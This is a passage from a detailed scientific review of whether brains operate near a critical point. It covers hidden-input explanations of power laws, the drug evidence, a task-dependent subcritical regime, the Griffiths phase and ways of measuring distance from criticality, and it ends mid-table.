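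For long avalanches this falls as T^(−2), exactly as in a critical branching process.

Zipf's law, another supposed sign of criticality, can be explained in a similar way. A system follows the law if its second most common state occurs half as often as its most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Mora and Bialek, in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010), argued that the law is a signature of criticality. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, showed that it arises whenever many units respond to a hidden variable that fluctuates widely enough. The law held even when they changed the spread of that variable a hundredfold. It also appeared in recordings of a blowfly neuron that responds to motion, and in a simple simulation of random firing driven by the same moving stimulus.

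In these models, an unconnected population with a single common rate did not properly satisfy the exponent relation. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023) simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons, each responding with its own random sensitivity to five slowly changing hidden inputs, and the relation held without careful tuning. A single hidden input was enough if it changed slowly, over about 10,000 time steps or more (30 seconds at 3 milliseconds per step).

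| System | a | b | Predicted γ | Measured γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ultracold atoms near their critical point | 1.72 | 2.31 | 1.82 | 1.77 |
| Brunel network away from a transition | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Unconnected neurons, one common rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Coin flips | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Unconnected neurons, five hidden inputs | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

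A model with hidden inputs also matches recordings from living brains better than the simplest critical model does. In recordings that satisfy the relation, γ is usually between 1.1 and 1.3. The simulations by Morrell and colleagues gave the same range, whereas γ is 2 in a critical branching process. This match is not decisive, because recording only some of the neurons, or using wider time bins, also changes the measured exponents. Morrell and colleagues allow that some networks, perhaps including those grown in a dish, may really behave like critical branching processes.

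Morrell and colleagues suggest a different explanation for what happened when Ma and colleagues covered a rat's eye. The sudden loss of input would leave neurons poorly adapted to their new input, and the power laws would disappear from recordings of ordinary length. They would return as the neurons adjusted their sensitivity and firing thresholds. On this account, the brain restores the match between neurons and their inputs, and has no setpoint for criticality. Morrell and colleagues offer this as speculation, and nobody has tested it against the setpoint view in the same animals.

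Part of the disagreement is about what "critical" means. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (Ngampruetikorn, Nemenman and Schwab, 2023) calls a system critical if the information that one half carries about the other keeps growing with the system's size. It calls the criticality intrinsic if it comes from interactions tuned to a critical point, and extrinsic if it comes from a fluctuating hidden variable. In the paper's examples, each doubling of the system adds a quarter of a bit of this information for a fully connected magnet at its critical temperature, nothing for the magnet away from that temperature, and half a bit for independent units that share a hidden variable. The two kinds of criticality merge smoothly into each other, so experiments could not distinguish some intrinsically critical systems from extrinsic ones. The paper concludes that fine-tuning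 is not the most likely explanation for the signs of criticality in biology.

### Evidence that connections matter

Beggs accepts that random processes can imitate many signs of criticality. But he replies that they differ from real neural networks in that their criticality doesn't depend on interactions between units, they don't process information, and they have no long-range temporal correlations.

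The temporal correlations are the easiest to check. If the spread of a fluctuating total grows as L^H over a window of length L, then H is 0.5 for a process without memory, such as the coin flips, and quadrupling the window doubles the spread. EEG recordings from people give values of H between 0.55 and 0.85, so earlier activity has a lasting influence on later activity. These values rule out the coin flips as an explanation, but they are weaker evidence against other hidden inputs, since a slowly changing input would also make activity similar from one moment to the next. Beggs concedes that adding some feedback might give random-walk models long-range correlations too.

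Touboul and Destexhe had found that the variety of firing patterns in the Brunel model, measured as entropy, rose and then stayed high, with no peak at a transition. Beggs replied that varied output isn't useful unless it depends on the input. He switched off the random background input, stimulated different numbers of neurons, and measured the mutual information between stimulus and response. The mutual information peaked when inhibition was about three times as strong as excitation, close to the setting where activity took longest to die away. Adding random input lowered the peak. When he disconnected the neurons but kept a strong shared input, about 89% of the entropy remained, so most of the variety had come from outside the network. This answers the objection for a network without background input, but a working cortex receives input all the time.

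The best evidence for interactions comes from drugs. If avalanches only reflected a shared input, weakening the connections between neurons should make little difference. Beggs and Plenz had already found that blocking inhibition with picrotoxin disrupted the power law in cortical slices, and Beggs lists further cases:

- Blocking excitatory connections with the drugs AP5 and DNQX also disrupted the power laws in cultures.
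- In living rats, bicuculline, which blocks inhibition, made avalanches supercritical, and muscimol, which strengthens inhibition, made them subcritical.
- In zebrafish larvae, heptanol, which blocks direct electrical connections between neurons, made the average avalanche shapes match less well.
- In people, antiepileptic drugs produced subcritical avalanches and weaker long-range temporal correlations.

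In cultures, blocking either excitation or inhibition also reduced the information the tissue transmitted about an electrical stimulus. The statistics therefore change in the directions the criticality hypothesis predicts, and the tissue's performance changes with them. Models in which neurons don't interact can't easily explain this.

The drugs do not eliminate every form of hidden input, though. In a living brain, shared input reaches neurons through the same kinds of synapses that the drugs affect, so blocking those synapses can cut off the input as well as the local interactions. Cultured slices avoid this problem because they receive no sensory input, but Morrell and colleagues note that a network's own large fluctuations could also produce a slow hidden variable within it.

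Beggs recommends removing a system's source of randomness and, separately, cutting its connections, to see whether the signs of criticality remain in each case. Researchers have done something similar with swarms of midges, whose movements showed correlations suggestive of criticality. The correlations disappeared when the researchers shielded the swarms from wind and changing light.

### Memory-induced long-range order

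Interactions between neurons could produce power laws without a critical point. Sipling and colleagues propose that this happens because neurons fire quickly but the resources they use recover slowly. Neurons need ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and synapses need vesicles, the small packets that hold their chemical messengers. Vesicles take seconds to recover, and ATP takes seconds to minutes. A neuron's supply of resources therefore depends on how recently it fired, and they call this dependence "memory".

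Two coupled equations describe the idea:

dρ/dt = F_ρ(ρ, R)

dR/dt = (1/τ_D) F_R(ρ, R)

Here ρ is the level of activity and R is the level of resources. Each function F gives the rate of change of one quantity and depends on the current values of both. τ_D is the ratio of the slow timescale to the fast one and is much greater than 1, so resources change much more slowly than activity. A burst leaves depleted neurons, which affect where later bursts can spread. Activity at one place and time can then influence activity far away and much later, even though each neuron interacts only with its neighbours. Sipling and colleagues call this memory-induced long-range order.

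Proponents of this view support it with simulations of a grid of neural populations, published by Sun and colleagues in 2025. Power laws appeared for every value of the model parameter τ_D between about 25 and 82. There was very little activity below that range, and activity never stopped above it. Within the range, two units in the same avalanche were on average almost as far apart as the grid allowed.

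Criticality should be much easier to disrupt. In the branching process, for example, lowering m from 0.99 to 0.9 shrinks the largest likely avalanches a hundredfold. Sipling and colleagues therefore argue that the brain may be in a phase of long-range order, as iron is magnetised at every temperature below its critical point, instead of balanced between two phases. They admit that nobody has worked out mathematically which phases such models have, and they prefer this explanation partly because it is simpler. A finite grid also blurs any transition, since correlations can't extend beyond its edges, so it matters whether the range stays as wide on much larger grids.

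The main alternative is self-organised criticality, in which a system's own dynamics draw it towards its critical point. Tian and colleagues explain that this works perfectly only if the network conserves activity, which networks of neurons that leak charge do not. A real brain would then hover in a region around the critical point, which makes this explanation harder to distinguish from a phase of long-range order. A system with slowly changing resources can also have a critical point. Mischke and colleagues built slow loss and replacement of atoms into their experiment, and the cloud of atoms still had a clear transition.

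Sipling and colleagues interpret the covered-eye experiment differently from both Ma and Morrell. Long-range order takes time to appear because the slow variables must build up a record of past activity. Covering the eye disturbs that record, so the power laws disappear and return only after a delay, without anything drawing the brain towards a critical point. But the power laws took up to two days to recover, far longer than vesicles or ATP take. Sipling and colleagues also count homeostatic scaling, in which neurons adjust the strength of their synapses over hours or days, among their slow variables. That fits the delay better, but it is also one of the mechanisms that could maintain a setpoint.

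The drug experiments don't distinguish between the two views either, because a strong enough drug could push a network out of a broad phase as well as away from a critical point. Sipling and colleagues propose changing the resource timescale, τ_D, instead. Researchers would grow neurons on an array of electrodes, track optically how quickly vesicles recover, and gradually add 2-deoxyglucose, which slows ATP production. Vesicles should then recover more slowly, which raises τ_D. If the network is in a broad phase, the power laws should persist over a wide range of doses. If it is near a critical point, the avalanche distribution should soon become exponential.

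The second result would be strong evidence against a broad phase. The first would be harder to interpret. Shew argues that many combinations of a brain's parameters may be critical, so a change in τ_D might move the network from one critical combination to another. A network that regulates itself might also restore its power laws during the experiment, so the researchers would need to measure quickly after each dose. The drug could also weaken neurons in other ways.

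Sipling and colleagues argue that memory-induced long-range order has all three features that Beggs found missing from random models: it comes from interactions, lasts over time, and can support computation. Their evidence for the third is memcomputing, which uses long-range order created by memory to solve hard computational problems and has beaten leading algorithms on some benchmarks. This shows that such order can be useful in an engineered system, but not that neurons use it in the same way. Sipling and colleagues also question whether brains need optimal processing, since a brain might only need to do each task well enough, after which saving energy could matter more.

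### Signatures without a critical point

A signature of criticality could still predict ability even if something other than criticality produced it. In the model of Schwab and colleagues, a small population follows Zipf's law only if its units respond strongly to the range of inputs they receive. Morrell and colleagues found that avalanche power laws were visible in shorter recordings when neurons carried more information about the hidden inputs. A clear signature in a short recording might therefore indicate that a network is well adapted to its inputs, and such adaptation is plausibly part of ability.

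In the simulations, networks that carried a lot of information and networks that carried little both satisfied the exponent relation, so Morrell and colleagues concluded that avalanche criticality alone did not predict optimal information transmission. Destexhe told Quanta Magazine that avalanches scale in much the same way in alert animals as in deeply anaesthetised ones, whose brains receive no sensory input, so the scaling may have nothing to do with processing information.

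If the signature arises without a critical point, there is also little theoretical reason to trust it in a new kind of system. A measure that predicts ability in brains has some chance of predicting performance in a network of silver nanowires if useful properties generally peak near critical points. But if the signature comes from shared inputs or the supply of ATP, its correlation with ability in people would not be evidence that it predicts performance in a device with different inputs and no ATP. A nanowire network that receives a randomly varying voltage, for example, might produce power laws that reflect only the voltage. Engineers would have to test whether the signature goes with better performance for each type of device and input.

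## The view that the best operating point depends on the task

A third group of researchers agrees that a network's distance from its critical point affects how well it works, but disagrees that closer is always better. The strong, lasting responses of a near-critical network help it detect a faint sound, but they interfere when sounds follow one another quickly, because the response to each is still going on when the next arrives. Viola Priesemann, Jens Wilting and Johannes Zierenberg, who worked together at the Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization in Göttingen, think that the cortex stays somewhat below the critical point and adjusts its distance from that point to suit the task.

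*Operating in a Reverberating Regime Enables Rapid Tuning of Network States* (Wilting, Dehning and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hunting animal, for which no single branching ratio, m, suits both waiting and attacking. While the animal lies in wait, its visual cortex should amplify the slightest movement anywhere in view, but once it attacks, the cortex should suppress everything except the prey.

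### Recordings below the critical point

*Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* (Priesemann, Wibral and colleagues, 2014) compared two simulated networks of 2,500 neurons with recordings from the hippocampus of awake rats, the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat and the prefrontal cortex of awake monkeys. Avalanche sizes in the recordings did not follow a power law. A lognormal distribution, in which very large avalanches are rarer, fit best in 16 of 17 experiments. The simulations matched the recordings well after the researchers sampled only 100 of the simulated neurons, added steady outside input so that avalanches overlapped, and set the connections to 98–99% of their critical strength.

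Recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of five people gave a more mixed result. Avalanche sizes closely followed a power law, but the other measures again pointed to a subcritical state. These electrodes recorded the combined signal of many neurons. Wilting and Priesemann explain that neighbouring electrodes can pick up some of the same neurons, which exaggerates correlations and can produce a power law even in a subcritical network.

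Recording individual neurons causes the opposite problem, because an experiment picks up perhaps a hundred neurons out of millions. The usual way to estimate m is to measure how strongly activity in one time step predicts activity in the next, and this prediction is poor when most of the neurons are out of view. In a simulated network with m = 0.9, Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, obtained an estimate of 0.31 from a tenth of the neurons and 0.05 from a hundredth. Their solution was to compare activity across many delays. The strength of the prediction after k steps is

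r(k) = b × m^k

where b is an unknown factor that depends on how many neurons are missing. Since b is the same at every delay, the rate at which r(k) fades gives m. For 50 neurons in the cat, the usual method gave 0.27 and the new one 0.984.

Across the rats, cat and monkeys, m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998 in steps of 4 milliseconds, with a median of 0.984. Activity therefore faded over 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds, with a median of 247 milliseconds. The researchers call this range the reverberating regime, because input echoes through the network before dying out. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* reports that the prediction faded exponentially, as the branching model requires, in 14 of 21 recordings. In 18 of the 21, a simulation with the estimated m accounted for avalanche sizes better than a critical network or independent neurons did.

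Priesemann and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no study showing power laws in the spikes of awake animals. But *Irregular spiking of pyramidal neurons organizes as scale-invariant neuronal avalanches* (Bellay, Klaus and colleagues, 2015) reported scale-invariant avalanches in the upper layers of the cortex of awake rats. The team imaged the neurons' activity with a microscope, so differences in method or brain area may explain the conflict.

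A subcritical estimate could also mean that the brain tends toward criticality but can't get any closer. Wilting and Priesemann say they cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely. Their method could easily distinguish the recordings from simulated networks with m = 0.9999, which, like a brain, had a finite size and outside input. A simple network can therefore get closer to criticality than the recorded brains were. But a living brain has complications that the simulation lacked, and some of them might keep it farther from criticality.

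Outside input may explain why brain slices in a dish look critical and living brains look subcritical. In the branching model, a fraction 1 − m of all activity comes from outside the network, or 2% when m is 0.98. If neurons adjust their connections to keep their average firing rate constant, doubling the input raises the outside share to 4% and lowers m to 0.96. If the input almost disappears, as it does in a dish, m rises towards 1. Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann found in simulations that stronger input moves such a network farther below the critical point. This mechanism responds only to the firing rate, so the brain's position below the critical point could be a by-product of steady input rather than an adaptation to its tasks.

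### The safety margin

Researchers have linked the runaway activity of supercritical networks to epileptic seizures. Connections between neurons change all the time, so a network very close to the critical point could cross it by accident. Wilting and colleagues estimated how much room a network needs. The strength of a single synapse varies by about 50% over hours and days. A cortical neuron has roughly 10,000 synapses, and if they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out. The neuron's total effect on others then varies by

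0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005

or 0.5%. A margin of three standard deviations, which would keep the network stable 99.9% of the time, is therefore 1.5%. That corresponds to m = 0.985, almost exactly the median in the recordings.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because a network's stability depends on the average over all its neurons, which varies much less than a single neuron if the neurons vary independently. With 10,000 neurons, the same calculation gives a margin of only 0.015%. But anything that changes many synapses at once, such as a hormone, would require a larger margin. The editorial *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* describes work by Richner and colleagues in which a fixed balance of excitation and inhibition could not keep a network stable, but feedback could, for example from neurons that respond less after firing repeatedly. A network with good feedback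 might therefore need hardly any margin.

### Costs and benefits near the critical point

Responses also become less reliable near the critical point. Suppose the number of neurons each spike activates follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.98 then makes the average avalanche five times as large, from 10 spikes to 50, but increases the standard deviation across trials almost twelvefold, from 30 to 350.

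Wilting and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula:

value = (1 − m)^(−p) − α(1 − m)^(−q)

Here p is how steeply the benefits rise near the critical point, q is how steeply the costs rise, and α is how much the costs matter for the task. If the costs rise more steeply than the benefits, the best m is below 1. With p = 1 and q = 2, for example, the best m is 1 − 2α, so a task with α = 0.01 is best done at m = 0.98 and a task with α = 0.1 at m = 0.8. If the benefits rise more steeply, the best m is 1, the critical point. The formula does not give the values of p, q or α for any real task, so we cannot use it alone to determine which case applies to the brain.

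A network slightly below the critical point is also easy to adjust. Raising m from 0.94 to 0.99 makes it six times as sensitive to input, while raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 makes it only 11% more sensitive. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how strongly neurons respond, can act on a small population within a few hundred milliseconds. Wilting and colleagues propose that the brain uses such small changes to switch between tasks, an idea they call dynamic adaptive computation.

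Brain areas seem to differ in the way this view predicts. In macaques, activity fades over about 100 milliseconds in an area that processes touch and about 300 milliseconds in frontal areas, which combine information over longer periods. Morales, di Santo and Muñoz, in *Quasiuniversal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics*, likewise found that regions of the mouse brain were close to instability, some closer than others, although they studied a different critical point. An area's distance from the critical point can also change with the brain's state. In recordings from people, *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* found the largest avalanches in deep sleep and the smallest in REM sleep. There is less evidence that an area changes m from one task to the next, and Wilting and colleagues leave the link between such changes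 and task requirements to future work.

### A worked example: memory

A simple model of memory illustrates why the best m can depend on the task. It is only an illustration and does not describe any particular brain. Let x(t) be the state of a network at time t, and let

x(t) = m × x(t − 1) + u(t)

where u(t) is a new random input at each step, independent of the earlier ones. The network keeps a fraction m of its previous state and adds the new input. An input from k steps ago has therefore shrunk to m^k of its original size, while the variance of x is 1/(1 − m²) times the variance of one input. The squared correlation between the present state and the input from k steps ago is

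m^(2k) × (1 − m²)

This is the share of the variation in the present state that comes from that one input. The first factor grows with m, because old inputs fade more slowly. The second shrinks, because the other inputs fade more slowly too and obscure the one of interest. Setting the derivative with respect to m² to zero shows that the share is largest when

m² = k/(k + 1)

The best m is therefore 0 for the current input, 0.71 for the input one step ago, 0.95 for ten steps ago and 0.995 for a hundred steps ago. The table gives the share for each combination.

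| m | Current input | 1 step ago | 10 steps ago | 100 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 25% | 0.05% | almost 0% |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 3.5% | 0.0007% |
| 0.995 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.90% | 0.37% |

The shares sum to exactly 1 over all k from zero upwards, for any m from 0 up to but not including 1. Moving towards the critical point shifts memory from recent inputs to older ones without increasing the total. With time steps of 4 milliseconds, the median m of 0.984 from the animal recordings would be best for recalling an input from about 120 milliseconds ago.

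The model has only one unit, whereas a brain has many, which can hold traces of different lengths at once. It is also linear, so it cannot compare two inputs or respond only above a threshold, and most interesting tasks require operations like these. Finally, it assumes that the rest of the brain can read x perfectly. If each reading instead has a random error with the same variance as one input, total memory is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.92 at m = 0.95, and it approaches 1 at the critical point, so moving towards criticality does add memory.

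More complicated systems can also have different best settings for different tasks. *Neurodegenerative disease of the brain* reports that a neuromorphic chip did a complex task best at its critical point and a simple one best farther from it. In *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022), a simulated reservoir switched between two tasks when its baseline input changed.

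### The Griffiths phase

If the parts of a network differ enough, the critical point can stretch into a range of settings that physicists call a Griffiths phase. For example, if some brain regions are easier to excite than others, they pass their transition first as overall excitability rises. From then until the last region passes its transition, the brain contains both active and quiet regions, and its avalanches can follow power laws throughout this range. A brain in this phase could change its excitability considerably without losing the benefits of criticality, and healthy people could differ in where they are within it.

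Wu, Chialvo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks*, looked for a Griffiths phase in brain scans of 990 people at rest. They measured how closely 246 brain regions fluctuated in step, on a scale from 0 (no synchrony) to 1 (perfect synchrony). For each person, they calculated the average synchrony and the entropy of synchrony, which measures how varied it was during the scan. Entropy was highest in people with an average synchrony of about 0.5 and lower in people with averages above or below that. This inverted U accounted for 62% of the differences in entropy between people, and Wu and colleagues interpret its peak as the transition between asynchronous and synchronous activity. However, any measure with fixed limits tends to produce a curve of this shape, because synchrony can't vary much in a person whose average is close to 0 or 1.

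The differences between regions are better evidence for a Griffiths phase. Wu and colleagues compared three groups of 30 people, with average synchrony of 0.37, 0.48 and 0.63. As synchrony increased across the groups, the frontal and temporal lobes passed through the transition along with the whole brain. The parietal, insular, limbic and occipital regions started at the transition and moved beyond it, while subcortical structures reached it only in the highest group.

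The researchers then built a model of the 246 regions, with connections taken from scans of nerve fibres. A resting region became excited when the input from its excited neighbours passed a threshold. When all regions had the same threshold, power laws appeared only in a narrow range of overall excitability. Giving the regions different thresholds widened this range, mostly on the subcritical side. The avalanche exponents changed across the range but still satisfied the exponent relation. A moderate spread of thresholds matched the scans best, though this is partly circular because the researchers had based the thresholds on synchrony in the same scans. They estimated that about 78% of the participants were in the Griffiths phase, but the limits of this phase depend on how large a deviation from a power law they accepted.

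Memory was best in people with a brain synchrony of about 0.5. General ability tended to be higher in people with more synchronous brains, including those beyond the Griffiths phase. Processing speed and crystallised intelligence (largely acquired knowledge) were higher in people with less synchronous brains. If this is right, distance from criticality cannot be used to rank people by ability, because two people equally far from the critical point but on opposite sides of it would be good at different things.

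The evidence for these profiles is weak, however. Wu and colleagues fitted cubic curves to the averages of only five groups. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers and can pass close to almost any five points, so the good fits mean little. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Segregation, integration and balance of large-scale resting brain networks*, had already analysed individual scores for 991 people from the same dataset. They measured whether each person's brain activity was more integrated across the whole brain or more segregated into separate modules. People with more integrated activity tended to score higher on general ability, which was estimated mainly from reasoning tests, while those with more segregated activity tended to score higher on crystallised intelligence and speed. But each relation accounted for less than 3% of the differences between people. Memory was nearly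 half a standard deviation better in people whose brains balanced integration and segregation. Because the studies share a dataset, their agreement is not an independent replication.

### The reply from the setpoint view

Hengen describes criticality, according to WashU, as "the optimal computational state of the brain", which seems to contradict the idea that the best state depends on the task. But he and Shew treat the ability to move around near criticality as part of their hypothesis in *BI 216 Woodrow Shew and Keith Hengen*, their interview with Middlebrooks on the Brain Inspired podcast. Hengen gives the example of a basketball player whose brain leaves criticality during a practised jump shot. Similarly, *Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks* found that how far waking pushed rats away from criticality depended on what they were doing, and it treats these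 departures and the recovery from them as a single mechanism.

This reply brings the two views close together, since under both the brain now moves toward and away from the critical point but spends most of its time near it. The remaining difference is where the brain settles. If criticality is the setpoint, departures are temporary and the brain should return as close to m = 1 as it can, whereas if the best point depends on the task, the target itself varies between tasks and is usually below 1.

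Researchers could test whether the best operating point depends on the task by training animals to remember a signal over short and long delays while measuring the branching parameter, m, in the same brain area. If it does, m should settle at a higher value for the long delays, and a drug that pushed m closer to 1 should make the animals worse at the short ones. If criticality is best for both, the drug should improve performance at both delays, or at least not harm it, as long as m stays below 1.

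## Can distance from criticality be measured?

Researchers cannot measure a brain's control parameter directly, so they use recordings of its activity to estimate how far it is from criticality. A good estimate would change steadily as a network approached its critical point, show which side of that point the network was on, and not depend on how many neurons were recorded. Every measure in use fails to meet at least one of these requirements under some conditions.

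### The branching ratio and the decay time

The usual estimate of the branching ratio, m, is too low when a recording misses neurons. It gives b × m instead of m, where

b = α² × Var(A) / Var(a)

Here α is the fraction of neurons in the recording, A is the activity of the whole network, a is the activity in the recording, and Var is the variance. Chance partly determines which spikes the recording captures. This adds random variation that does not carry over to the next time step, so b falls below 1. Wilting and Priesemann estimated m as 0.02 from a single unit in a simulated network of 10,000 units whose true m was 0.99. A longer recording does not correct this error, because it comes from the missing neurons.

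Their multistep method avoids this bias by comparing activity across many delays. They also tested it on measles in Germany, where they expected the official reports to include nearly every case. Here m is the average number of people each patient infects. The usual method and the multistep method agreed on the full reports, but when the researchers deleted cases at random, only the multistep method still estimated m correctly.

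The correction assumes that the network is in a steady state and that the recorded activity is, on average, proportional to the activity of the whole network. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) notes that the result holds for random sampling, whereas electrodes tend to pick up neurons that are close together. Input that changes over time usually makes m look too high, because neurons that respond to the same stimulus become active together. Wilting and Priesemann therefore rejected recordings in which the correlations levelled off above zero.

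Distance from criticality is especially hard to measure in experiments with many short trials. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) recommends analysing each trial against its own average if average activity varies between trials. But Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2020) point out in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* that this introduces a bias when trials are short.

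The same fit gives the decay time, τ, which, unlike m, does not depend on the width of the time step. Spitzner and colleagues recovered a simulated process's true decay time of 49.5 steps from 5% of its events. Rhythms can distort the result. Activity in a rat's hippocampus rose and fell about six times a second, which would have biased the decay time from a simple exponential fit. Adding a term for the rhythm gave an estimate of about 1.5 seconds.

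### Slow changes in brain rhythms

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined signal of very many neurons, so there are no individual spikes to count. Researchers instead look for long-range temporal correlations in the strength of brain rhythms, such as the alpha rhythm at 8–13 cycles per second. The standard method is detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA):

1. Filter the signal to keep one rhythm, and extract its amplitude over time.
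2. Subtract the average amplitude and keep a running total of the differences.
3. Cut the running total into windows of equal length, remove the straight-line trend from each window, and calculate the standard deviation of what remains.
4. Repeat with longer and longer windows.

If the average standard deviation grows as a power of the window length, that power is the DFA exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means the signal has no memory, and a higher one means it has long-range correlations, as in Beggs's comparison of EEG recordings with coin flips. *Functional excitation-inhibition ratio indicates near-critical oscillations across frequencies* (Diachenko, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) treats signals with exponents below 0.6 as random, because a random signal of limited length can score slightly above 0.5.

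The exponent does not show which side of the critical point a network is on. In *Measurement of excitation-inhibition ratio in autism spectrum disorder using critical brain dynamics*, Bruining, Hardstone and colleagues (2020) varied the balance of excitation and inhibition in a model network. The exponent was highest at an intermediate balance and fell on both sides, so a subcritical and a supercritical network could have the same exponent. The amplitude of the rhythm rose steadily with excitation, so it did not mark the critical point.

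Bruining and colleagues found a way to combine the two. The amplitude varies from moment to moment even if a network's connections are fixed. In a subcritical network, stronger activity should go with stronger temporal correlations, as it does when excitation increases. In a supercritical network, it should go with weaker ones. They defined the functional excitation/inhibition ratio as

fE/I = 1 − r

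where r is the correlation between amplitude and normalised fluctuation across windows of about five seconds. To get the normalised fluctuation, they divided the running total in each window by the window's average amplitude before completing step 3. A ratio below 1 indicates a subcritical network, and a ratio above 1 a supercritical one.

In the simulations, the ratio had a correlation of 0.96 with an index based on avalanche sizes. It averaged 0.99 in the EEGs of 176 healthy adults at rest. In 18 people who took zolpidem, a sleeping drug that strengthens inhibition, the ratio fell as expected and returned to normal within hours.

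The ratio's main weakness is that a signal with no long-range correlations also has an r of about 0, which gives a ratio of about 1. A network far from criticality can therefore look critical. To avoid this, researchers calculate the ratio only if the DFA exponent is above 0.6, although *Resting-state oscillations reveal disturbed excitation–inhibition ratio in Alzheimer's disease patients* used 0.55 to keep more brain regions. In one of their datasets, Diachenko and colleagues lost an average of 18% of channels to this kind of threshold when people had their eyes closed and 31% when they had them open.

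The lost channels are probably the ones farthest from criticality, so averaging the rest may make a brain look closer to critical than it is. Noise in the remaining channels also weakens r and pulls the ratio towards 1. The average of 0.99 in healthy adults is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the response to zolpidem is better evidence that the ratio measures something real.

### Spin-glass susceptibility

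Functional MRI is much slower than EEG but covers the whole brain. Ezaki, Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Closer to critical resting-state neural dynamics in individuals with higher fluid intelligence*, used scans of 138 adults at rest. At each of 258 moments, they marked each of 264 brain regions as active (+1) or inactive (−1). They then fitted an Ising model, with brain regions in place of the atoms in a magnet. The model gives each pattern of activity an energy,

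E = −Σ hᵢSᵢ − Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ

where Sᵢ is the state of region i, hᵢ is its tendency to be active, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between regions i and j. The second sum counts each pair once. The lower a pattern's energy, the more often it occurs.

Ezaki and colleagues varied the average and the spread of the links and simulated the results. In one phase, called paramagnetic, regions switched on and off almost at random. In another, nearly all regions took the same state. In the third, the spin-glass phase, each region tended to stay in its own state, but there was no common direction. The boundary between the paramagnetic and spin-glass phases is the critical point that concerned them, and the quantity that peaks there is the spin-glass susceptibility,

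χ = (1/N) Σ cᵢⱼ²

where N is the number of regions and cᵢⱼ is the covariance between regions i and j, including each region with itself. The pooled data were on the paramagnetic side of the boundary. A higher χ should therefore mean that a person is closer to it, and the researchers compared χ with IQ scores on this basis.

Calculating one person's χ requires only the covariances, so χ rises whenever regions fluctuate together more strongly, whatever the reason. Suppose each region is active half the time. If no regions are correlated, χ is 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, positive or negative, χ is 3.6, and at 0.2 it is 11.5. Head movement or drowsiness could cause such changes. Chance also raises χ. With 258 independent measurements, unrelated regions would give a χ of about 2 instead of 1, and a shorter scan would give a higher value.

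Fitting the model can also bias the estimated distance from criticality. *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour* (2023) generated data from a model with known parameters and fitted it by the method Ezaki and colleagues used. When samples were small, the fitted model looked closer to critical than the original. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated subcritical networks after selecting the most active and correlated neurons.

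The size of the error depends on the amount of data. *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons* (2014) fitted models of 100 real neurons with as little as a tenth of the recording, and the signs of criticality hardly changed. But Ezaki and colleagues estimated 34,716 links from about 35,600 time points pooled across all their volunteers, so the exact position of the boundary in their diagram is uncertain.

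Measuring distance by a model's parameters is also a problem. *On the criticality of inferred models* (2011) shows that a small change in parameters alters a model's behaviour a lot near a critical point and very little far from one, so two models with similar parameters may behave differently. The paper suggests measuring distance by how easily one could tell models apart using data. By this measure, fitted models are usually much farther from criticality than their parameters indicate.

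### Distance in bits per unit of time

In *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* (2026), Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues, including Hengen and Shew, built a measure called d₂ on this principle. It is the measure Hengen discussed with Middlebrooks.

Measuring distance from criticality in a single signal, such as the total number of spikes in each time bin, first requires defining criticality for that signal. One definition uses coarse-graining, which means removing fine detail. A Fourier transform separates a mathematical model of the signal into fast and slow fluctuations. Coarse-graining discards everything above a chosen frequency and rescales the rest to fill the original range. After enough coarse-graining, a model with a finite memory turns into white noise, in which every value is independent of the others. A critical model instead approaches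 a form that still has correlations and that further coarse-graining does not change.

To apply this to data, the researchers fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of the signal from the previous n values:

x(t) = φ₁x(t − 1) + φ₂x(t − 2) + … + φₙx(t − n) + noise

The numbers φ₁ to φₙ are the history weights. Such a model can be critical only if

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = 1

If the signal has stayed 10 units above its average for n steps, its expected next value depends on the sum of the weights. If they sum to 0.9, the expected value is 9 units above average, so the signal tends to return. If they sum to 1, the expected value is still 10 units above average, so the signal has no tendency to return and slow fluctuations can grow without limit.

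The distance from criticality is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence rate between the fitted model, A, and any critical model, B:

distance = minimum over B of the average of log₂(P_A / P_B) per time step

P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the two models assign to the same data, and the average is over data that A produces. The result is in bits per time step. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the data came from A rather than from the critical model.

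With only one history weight, φ, the formula reduces to

d₂ = ½ log₂(2 / (1 + φ))

if the critical model also has only one weight. The table shows how long it would take to rule out the nearest critical model with odds of about 1,000 to 1, or 10 bits.

| φ | d₂ (bits per step) | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
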